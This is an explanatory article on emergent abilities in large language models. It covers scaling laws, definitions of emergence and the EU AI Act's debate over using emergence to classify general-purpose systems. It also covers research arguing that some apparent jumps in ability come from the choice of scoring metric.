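# Identifying Emergent AI Abilities Before a System Is Scaled Up

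## What it means for an ability to emerge with scale

In AI research, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models of the same kind have. The idea caught on in 2022, after researchers collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing while bigger ones succeeded. Developers would like to know about such abilities before they pay for a bigger model, and regulators would like to know in advance too. Some policy researchers have proposed using emergence to decide which systems count as general-purpose. How much developers and regulators can know in advance depends partly on what "emergent" means, and people use the word in several ways.

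### Models, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic involved, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that provided many of the early examples of emergent abilities, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3·10²³ FLOP to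 train.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N tokens it is the average

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Lower is better. (Perplexity is the same quantity put through an exponential.) Loss falls with scale in a remarkably orderly way, roughly as L ≈ a·C^(−b) for training compute C and two fitted constants a and b, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law.

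People use models for downstream tasks, such as solving maths problems or answering legal questions, and a low loss matters mainly because it tends to go with success at those tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring them. The score a model would get by guessing is called the chance floor. It is about 25% on MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and about zero on a test where the model must write out the sum of two numbers. Two models that score at the chance floor look identical, even if one is much closer to getting the answers right. Most of the early studies tested models by few-shot prompting, in which researchers put a few solved examples in the input, followed by a new question, without changing the model's parameters.

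After pretraining, developers post-train the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used. The classic emergence curves plot ability against the scale of pretraining, so they cover only one of the ways a system now gains abilities.

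### The definition of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), this is still the most widely used definition. It goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts behave in qualitatively new ways. On a graph of score against training compute, the score for an emergent ability stays at chance level until compute passes some threshold, and then rises.

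One of their curves comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, and covers three-digit addition and subtraction together with two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters, at about 2·10²² FLOP, rises sharply above it. Google's LaMDA makes the same turn later, at 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues listed about two dozen thresholds of this kind, and a handful of them give an idea of the range:

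| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 9·10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3·10²² | 13 billion |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1·10²³ | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5·10²³ | 280 billion |
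| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 2.5·10²⁴ | 540 billion |

In the top two rows, a model about 300 times smaller managed much longer sums when it was fine-tuned and had room to write out intermediate steps.

Under this definition, an ability is absent below some scale, and nobody could have predicted its arrival by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei and colleagues infer the second claim from the first, but the inference is weaker than it looks. Scores of zero give no trend to extrapolate, but a forecaster can look at other measurements. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near the floor. They still could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply. Critics have since argued that some of the jumps come from the scoring rule and not from the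 model.

Whether an ability is absent from a smaller model also depends on how much accuracy counts as having it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives GPT-3's results for three-digit addition alone. Accuracy was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues date three-digit arithmetic to the 13-billion model, presumably because 8% is clearly above zero. Someone who wanted to rely on the model's answers would date it to the 175-billion model. The definition has no rule for choosing between them, and because OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those two sizes, the figures can't show how sharply accuracy rose.

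The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on how a model is built and trained. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion both performed near chance, while Google's later PaLM succeeded with only 62 billion and less training compute. Better data and a different way of splitting up digits may explain the difference, but the experiment that would separate the causes was too expensive to run. Results from fine-tuning models to follow instructions varied in a similar way. It made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at 68 billion, but another team later got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The definition therefore has to compare models of the same kind, because an ability such as arithmetic has no single threshold that applies to all models.

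The WiC benchmark, in the last row of the table, best illustrates the claim about forecasting. GPT-3 stayed at chance on it in one-shot tests, even at full size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which reads only from left to right like GPT-3, then rose above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers knew the model best, but they had misjudged from its flat results what would improve performance.

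### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, centred their paper on the contrast between the orderly change in loss and the less predictable change in abilities. Loss is an average over a very broad distribution of text, so performance on a specific task, which accounts for a tiny part of that text, can change a great deal while the average hardly moves. Suppose that the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million, and that a model goes from hopeless to perfect on them, cutting its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. Its overall loss drops by 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

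Their other two examples are milder than the arithmetic. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, barely above chance, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models for writing programs, the share of generated programs that solved their assigned problem rose from 6% to 13% when the parameter count doubled from 68 to 138 billion. It had risen very little over the previous hundredfold increase in parameters. That gain in the success rate is arguably a jump, though a buyer might not have seen a new ability in it.

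Developers can predict fairly well what loss a model will reach on a given training budget, which makes a large investment less risky, but they may still not know what the model will be able to do.

Ganguli and colleagues add that large models accept any input on any subject, so an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody tries the right prompt. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found inputs that let them discuss any topic with it. Someone has to think of an ability before they can forecast it, and getting better at extrapolating performance curves won't identify the abilities nobody has thought of.

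Despite experience since 2022, how and why models acquire new capabilities is still "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the 2026 safety report as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

### Three uses of the word

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe how researchers have used the word "emergent". Many use it to mean a sudden improvement with scale, as do, in their reading, most of the roughly 100 papers covered in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Others use it for any ability the model wasn't explicitly trained for, such as reasoning by analogy or handling legal questions.

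Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergent" for something stricter. In complexity science, a property is emergent when a system has organised itself so that a shorter, coarser description predicts its behaviour and the microscopic details no longer matter. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, where an engineer can use bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking individual molecules. For a language model, the equivalent would be new coarse-grained structure inside the network, meaning a small set of internal variables that explains how it does the task without reference to individual weights. They name five kinds of evidence (new organisation as parts are added, phase transitions, compression, new basic building blocks for encoding regularities, and generalisation to different tasks) and expect at least some of them to be present,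 but they do not require the ability to appear abruptly.

An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. GPT-3 set a record on a trivia benchmark from a few examples in the prompt, without training specifically for that task, but its score had risen smoothly and predictably with size. Developers trained models directly to follow instructions, yet the training helped only the large ones. OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board without any scaling. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call even this emergent, since a later study found something closer to a collection of rules of thumb. A computer program that works only once someone adds the last missing loop improves abruptly, but it isn't emergent in the strict sense.

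The strict sense usefully directs attention to what happens inside the model, but it is hard to apply. External behaviour cannot establish it, and Krakauer and colleagues concede that nobody knows beforehand which tasks a model will master simply by growing and which need a qualitative change in its internal structure. The plainer usage is more practical for forecasting. In what follows, an emergent ability is one that is absent from smaller models and present in larger models of the same kind, whatever the mechanism and however steeply performance rises. The definition does not require unpredictability, because the aim is to find out whether anyone could have foreseen the ability.

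### Not yet predicted, or not predictable

People may fail to predict an ability because current forecasting methods are limited, or because of something about the system itself. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau (1997) defined the second, stronger possibility precisely. His definition applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how the parts change from one step to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

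Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows forever was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that the need to run it has nothing to do with human ignorance. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, though it would finish sooner.

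For a language model, the rule is the training algorithm, the starting conditions include the initial weights and the order of the data, and the large-scale property might be "gets most three-digit sums right". The philosopher Havlík (2025) takes roughly this view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He argues that nobody can derive a network's behaviour analytically from its neurons, and that it is practically impossible to predict when an ability will appear. His evidence includes a finding that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the outcome of training as much as redrawing all the weights.

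Loss follows a smooth law despite that sensitivity, so small low-level disturbances do not make all high-level behavior unpredictable. Physics offers a parallel. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) points out that physicists failed to predict most new states of matter, including superconductivity, even though they knew the laws that govern the particles. They did predict a few, such as topological insulators, by working from simplified models of the material instead of its full microscopic description.

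Bedau allows for something similar. Nobody can tell by inspection whether a random Life grid will soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the board, but running enough random grids reveals a dependable statistical law for how often gliders appear. Approximate shortcuts also exist. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a network with too little computing power to run every step of a similar grid world has to learn its recurring patterns and how they collide instead.

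There is little proof on either side. Bedau acknowledges that claims of weak emergence usually rest on experience, and *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) left open the problem of proving, even for very simple automata, that no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself.

The difference matters to anyone who wants advance warning of an ability. If the ability is merely unpredicted so far, finer measurements or more small training runs may make it predictable, and past failures to predict it are weak evidence that future attempts will fail. If it is weakly emergent, predicting it exactly takes at least as much computation as training the model, and a forecaster can at best find a statistical law like Bedau's for gliders. Bedau could run as many grids as he liked to find his law, but a developer about to train the largest model yet has no runs at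 that size to count, and must hope that a regularity found among smaller models continues to hold.

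## Emergence as a test for general-purpose systems

The idea of classifying AI systems by emergence arose from a problem in drafting the European Union's AI Act. In April 2021 the European Commission published a draft that graded systems by the risk of their intended use. This approach suits software built for one task, such as screening job applicants. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier, could be used for many tasks, and the draft contained no specific provisions for such systems.

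### A law built on intended purpose

The draft followed EU product-safety law, in which a product's purpose determines which rules apply. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. The choice is easy because the manufacturer knows what the fabric is for.

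In the draft AI Act, the intended purpose was the use that the provider named in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It helped decide whether a system was high-risk and, if so, how the provider had to test it, how accurate it had to be and how long to keep its logs. The provider also had duties at the design stage, such as identifying foreseeable risks and choosing training data that suited the people the system would affect. Boine and Rolnick point out that a company can follow such rules only if it sets the purpose before it builds the system. A general-purpose AI system (GPAIS) has no fixed purpose, and its provider builds it before people decide which of many distinct tasks to use or adapt it for.

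The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, changed its position on general-purpose AI systems (GPAIS) twice in about a year. Its November 2021 text exempted GPAIS because they had no intended purpose. In May 2022 it proposed putting most of the high-risk duties on any GPAIS that might be used in a high-risk setting, unless the provider had excluded such uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could have avoided these duties simply by writing in the exclusion. The November 2022 text, which the Council adopted five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, kept some duties but left their details to a later act.

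All these versions needed a boundary between fixed-purpose and general-purpose systems. In *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Madiega (2023) reported that scientists had warned that a law tied to intended purpose would cover particular applications but not the models underneath them. The duties would then fall on whoever deployed the model, often a school, a court or an emergency service without the resources to make somebody else's model comply.

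### Who thought they were general-purpose

The Council's definition covered any system that its provider intended "to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, translation and question answering. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) objected that this could include methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

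Gutierrez, Uuk and three colleagues had suggested a different definition in 2022. They defined a GPAIS as a system that can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, or be adapted to do so, including some for which it was not "intentionally and specifically trained". The last condition matters most because, as *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* explains, it separates a system that can go beyond its training from a product that bundles many single-purpose programs.

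GPT-4 meets the condition because it can play chess. According to Boine and Rolnick, OpenAI did not deliberately train it to play, and it probably learned from games described in its training text, though it plays badly and loses track of the pieces. They call any ability a system was not deliberately trained to have emergent, and an examiner can check for one by testing GPT-4 alone. Uuk and colleagues instead based their criterion on Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, which requires a comparison with smaller models.

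Companies had trouble applying the official definition. In autumn 2022, Liebl and Klein showed a draft of it to AI start-ups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and asked whether it fitted their product (*AI Act Impact Survey*, 2022). Of the 112 that answered, 45% said yes. Another 13% were not sure, as Uuk and colleagues report.

These figures show how companies read the definition, and nobody checked whether they read it correctly. About a third of the start-ups had not looked into the AI Act before the survey, and the industry bodies behind the survey were calling for narrower rules. But the form's wording alone could explain much of the 45%. Image recognition was the first example on the form, so a firm that sold a single image-recognition tool could reasonably tick yes.

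### Four ways to draw the line

All the rival definitions relied on the idea of a distinct task, under various names, so Uuk and colleagues examined four ways to turn that idea into a test. They wanted a test to be practical (simple to apply and not too burdensome), flexible enough for vision, speech and robotics as well as language, and future-proof against unexpected advances.

One approach is to count the tasks a system can do. The policy researcher Moës proposed that the EU keep an official list of tasks and treat a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably do, for example, ten of them without substantial modification. Whether a system qualifies depends heavily on the list. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements but only 300 broader work activities. It has separate task statements for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, so a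 system could cross the threshold with one ability that is listed several times. Someone would also have to keep the list up to date.

A definition based on what systems could do in principle would cover too many of them, since even a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, though a bad one. The performance approach therefore requires a satisfactory score on benchmarks. These exist for many kinds of task, but regulators would have to agree on which benchmarks, metrics and pass mark to use, and a developer could misrepresent what its system can do to avoid scrutiny.

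Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a task that is new to it, whether from a few examples, an instruction alone or fine-tuning. A face-recognition system is of little use for anything but faces, whereas players of the fantasy game AI Dungeon were able to use it to access general-purpose GPT-3. Testing for adaptability works for images and virtual environments as well as for language. However, it would miss some systems that have no fixed purpose, because they do not adapt in this way.

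### What the emergence criterion requires

Under the emergence criterion, a system counts as general-purpose if it becomes able to do new, distinct tasks when its developer scales it up. Uuk and colleagues give the example of two models with the same architecture, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 100 billion, where only the larger can do certain tasks. An examiner can apply the other three approaches to a single system, but emergence is a difference between two systems, and a legal duty has to attach to one of them.

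Suppose a company sells the 1-billion-parameter model. Uuk and colleagues refer to a system's "potential for developing emergent abilities", and by that wording the small model counts as general-purpose, even though it can do none of the tasks in question and its maker may never build a larger one. The label could instead go to the 100-billion-parameter model, because it can do tasks that smaller models in its family cannot. But an examiner could count the tasks it can do or measure its performance directly, without comparing it to the smaller models. A start-up that has fine-tuned another company's model may not even have access to the rest of the family. Which models belong to a family is also debatable, since models as similar as GPT-3 and PaLM acquire abilities at different scales.

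As with the quantity approach, an examiner needs a list of tasks to test. Uuk and colleagues write that researchers have found more than 100 emergent abilities, citing *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), a catalogue by Wei, who also led the work behind the 2022 definition. In the catalogue, 67 entries are BIG-Bench tasks and 51 are MMLU subjects, so 86% of the list comes from two existing test suites. High-school microeconomics and high-school macroeconomics count as two abilities. The catalogue records what people had already thought to test, and near-duplicates inflate its total much as they would inflate a simple count of tasks.

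An experiment also can't show what a model would gain from scaling until the larger model exists. Uuk and colleagues compare training runs of 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Testing what the smaller model would gain from that much scaling would take 10,000 times its training compute. In Wei's catalogue, 25 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks emerged only with the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM. Before Google trained that version, an examiner with access to every other model in the catalogue would have marked all 25 as absent.

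### Before training, after training and after release

An official who reviews a planned model can know its size, its data, its compute budget and, from a scaling law, roughly what loss it will reach. The official may also have test results from smaller models trained with the same recipe, but scores at chance level are little help in predicting what the planned model will do. One small model's failure is weak evidence even about other small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), ten models of each size differed in the random seed that set their starting weights, and at small sizes some learned to continue a repeated sequence while others never did.

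Once the model exists, the official can run every benchmark on the list and compare the scores with those of smaller versions. The comparison shows which listed tasks this model can do that the smaller versions could not, at least with the prompts and scoring that the examiner used. But if the criterion refers to potential, the official must also consider what a still larger version would gain, and these scores do not settle that.

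The list is also incomplete. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to extend it automatically. They had one model invent tasks, write code to score them and discard any that resembled earlier ones, while a second model attempted the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter, at about ten cents each. Around 20% of proposals were still new at the end, which suggests the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o could do.

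GPT-4o failed some of the 1,330 tasks, so they can't be counted as 1,330 abilities. It solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but could not carry out three simple edits to a sentence in order. Human raters judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automated scores, though less so on the very difficult tasks, where a new ability would be most likely to show. The method also finds only tasks that a model generates, so it can add to the list of tasks but not complete it.

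After release, other people add to what a system can do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that the builders of a base model may not know how others will fine-tune it or for what purpose. Boine and Rolnick add that nobody can try every input in every context, and that test results can soon be out of date because providers keep retraining and updating their models. The official now has the best evidence so far, from real use, but it comes too late for any duty the provider should have met while designing the system.

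### A test that works in one direction

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that "qualifying systems cannot always be identified a priori." They conclude that observed or reasonably predicted emergence can support labeling a system general-purpose, but a lack of observed emergence may not be enough to rule the label out.

A failure to find emergent abilities has too many possible explanations to show that a system is not general-purpose. Perhaps nobody has trained a large enough version, the ability that would have appeared is not on the list of abilities tested, or the scoring hides partial progress. A system can also be general without any emergence if its abilities improved gradually with scale. Failures on individual tasks can also mislead, as GPT-3's did on the WiC benchmark. Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, which Wei and colleagues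 called prime candidates for future emergence.

Positive results can be wrong too, though less often. GPT-3 scored about 55% on the WiC development questions when given several examples, slightly better than guessing, but the gain disappeared on the official test set. A narrow system may also gain a real ability with scale and remain narrow, as when a translation program can handle idioms only above a certain size.

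Suppose a regulator has to classify 100 systems, of which 20 are general and 80 are narrow. Early tests show emergence in 8 of the general systems and 1 of the narrow ones.

| | Emergence seen early | Not seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General systems | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Narrow systems | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

A system picked at random has a 20% chance of being general. Observed emergence raises that chance to 89% (8 in 9). A negative result lowers it only to 13%, because 12 of the 91 systems without observed emergence are general. A regulator that relied on this test alone would miss 60% of general systems.

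How much a positive result tells us depends on how often narrow systems trigger the test. With 8 false alarms instead of 1, a positive result would be no more reliable than a coin toss. Uuk and colleagues call observed emergence "generally a good indication" of a general-purpose system, which is plausible, but they give no error rates. Researchers would have to agree on which systems are general before they could calculate any.

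### Named and unlisted abilities

A forecaster can work on a question like "Will the next model get at least 80% of three-digit sums right?" because it has a test set and a pass mark, and the result will show whether the forecast was right. The forecaster may fail, but knows what to measure in the smaller models, which isn't possible for an ability that nobody has listed.

A developer that tests a general-purpose system only for the uses it has in mind can miss an important one, such as predicting whether defendants will reoffend. According to Boine and Rolnick, the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI gave biased software for scoring defendants as one of its few concrete examples of harm. Ganguli and colleagues later tested general language models on this task. They used data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the same kind of case descriptions that earlier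 researchers had shown to human volunteers. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task partly because developers were not offering it. Boine and Rolnick cite the experiment as proof that a language model can stand in for purpose-built scoring software.

The difference matters less for classification, because a regulator deciding whether a system is general-purpose needs some assurance that it will gain several tasks, but doesn't need their names. The number of new tasks may be easier to forecast than which ones they will be, just as Bedau could predict how often gliders appear without predicting any particular one. In Wei's catalogue, PaLM accounts for 3 BIG-Bench tasks at 8 billion parameters, 14 more at about 60 billion and 25 more at 540 billion. Someone who saw those figures in 2022 could reasonably have expected a larger model to add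 others.

Three data points from one family of models are a weak basis for a law, and the count of emergent tasks has to stop rising once models can do everything in the suite. The count also leaves out how risky each ability is, which is the information a risk-based law most needs. Several of the 25 tasks that emerged with the largest PaLM model concern subjects such as proverbs and film dialogue, and they call for different rules from a single new ability to score defendants.

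### Keeping emergence as one test of four

Uuk and colleagues knew most of these weaknesses and still wanted to keep the criterion. They argue that if a system can become able to do tasks nobody planned, no one can confine it to a fixed set of uses, and that the law should recognise that current models may have undiscovered abilities. Where new tasks are foreseeable, they want them assessed. They would classify a system as GPAIS if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, though they thought the four worked best together.

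A one-directional test works fairly well when a system has to pass only one of four tests to qualify. The 12 general systems missed in the invented example could still qualify through the number of their tasks, their performance or their adaptability, so a negative result on emergence does little harm. False alarms, however, add up across the tests. If each test wrongly flagged a different narrow system, four companies would face duties meant for others, and Uuk and colleagues particularly wanted to spare the makers of simple, predictable systems.

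The harder objection is that emergence may add very little to the other three tests. It matters only for a system that does few tasks now, or does them poorly, and adapts badly, but whose larger successor will do many. Once the successor exists, the other tests should identify it. The criterion is therefore useful only for early notice, which is what it is worst at giving. It also does badly on two of the requirements set by Uuk and colleagues. They admit that it poses practical problems and that it is inflexible, because nearly all the evidence comes from language models, with a few "emergent-like" results from vision and reinforcement learning. They asked for more research into why some systems show emergence, and did not say how many new tasks should count, or over how large an increase in scale.

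Uuk (2023), in a summary of *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, looked to the Commission and the European standards bodies to take up the four approaches. The final Act, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), refers to "significant generality", which it does not define, and to competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether a model that does many different things, but only with proteins, would qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does count models that predict the structure of diverse molecules as general-purpose.

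Any test that brings extra duties also gives companies a reason to fail it. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately fall short of a threshold for the number of tasks or for performance. Start-ups also had a financial motive, because the investors whom Liebl and Klein surveyed expected to move money towards AI with a specific purpose. To evade a performance test, a company has to submit a misleadingly poor result, but it could evade an emergence test by training no smaller versions, testing few tasks or keeping the comparisons private. Researchers who study emergence rely on published comparisons, so the criterion could reduce the evidence needed to improve it. A regulator could require developers to test a series of smaller models and submit the scores, but that would still not reveal an ability that first appears in the largest one.

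## How the scoring of a task can create a sudden jump

An examiner compares small and large models by their scores, which depend on the scoring rule as well as on the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule accounts for many of the published jumps. Responding to Wei and colleagues, they argued that a model family can improve steadily and predictably with size while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

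### All the tokens or no credit

Schaeffer and colleagues start from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on the correct answers, −log p, falls smoothly as models grow, so that p, the probability of the right token, rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that researchers score the answers by exact match, which gives a point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. For an answer of L tokens (L now stands for length, not loss), and if errors on different tokens are independent,

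exact-match score ≈ p^L.

For answers of ten tokens this gives the following figures.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 adds 3 points to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 47. The average number of wrong tokens falls gradually throughout, but someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

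Longer answers also delay the rise in score. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states that an item with k parts, all of which must be right, needs k^(1/α) times the scale of a one-part item to reach the same score, where α is the exponent of the power law by which the error on each part falls with scale. If the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in scale, α is about 0.3, and a ten-token answer needs about 2,000 times the scale of a one-token answer.

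Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a digit may well get the next digit wrong too, and when errors cluster, more answers are completely right than p^L predicts. They use the formula because its shape resembles the published curves.

### Re-scoring the published cases

The 2022 BIG-Bench paper had already reported that accuracy could jump on a task while the loss on the same answers changed smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into predictions and tested them on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the scores for answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size. Schaeffer and colleagues then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance,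 the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with size.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most other model families, so they examined published results from BIG-Bench instead. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. In Wei's hand-made catalogue, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. This figure is informative because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, rather than using those two metrics for nearly everything. The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available, so Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's probabilities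 and the right answer, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared too.

The paper also raises the possibility that some jumps are due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 90,000 combinations (the paper says a million). Some of these will show a jump by chance, and a researcher who looks for jumps will find them.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a cutoff, larger networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. They also trained networks to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy again rose smoothly with network size, but it seemed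 to jump when they gave credit only for getting several characters right in a row.

The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show how many published jumps arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

### Probability on the wrong answers

A multiple-choice question needs only one answer, so p^L does not apply to it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the steps from the loss to the final score. The model first assigns the right option a probability among all the text it might produce. The scorer then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Accuracy is 1 if the right option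 then has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

The loss on the right answer therefore doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, which also affects accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If it gives each of three wrong options 0.2, it gets the question right, but if it gives one of them 0.6, it gets the question wrong. A model's answer can even go from right to wrong while its loss improves. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model now picks the wrong option.

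The 2024 paper tested this on five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when the score compared the right answer with the other options, and it fell further when the researchers converted the result to accuracy. Shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because they matter only when one of those options is close to overtaking the right answer.

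The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier paper, also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and here it tracked compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did. A smooth metric can therefore still be hard to predict. The 2024 paper suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but these probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the right answer was the same.

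### Small tests and very low success rates

Early progress is hard to detect on a small test. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. Chance alone moves the score by more than that about three times in ten, so a model whose true accuracy has risen to 28% is hard to distinguish from one that is guessing. The test would need about 830 questions for a 3-point gain to equal two standard errors.

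When the chance floor is zero, a test may miss rare successes. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right, like the one in the first row of the table above, has a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 items. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 models and found that even the smallest did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

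Researchers can detect rare successes by adding questions to a test or by asking a model the same question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) take the second approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples random answers until a set number, r, pass, and records the number of attempts, K. They usually set r to one or two and stop at 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is r/K. If r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 0.0025%. A single estimate is very noisy, so they average the estimates across the questions in a test.

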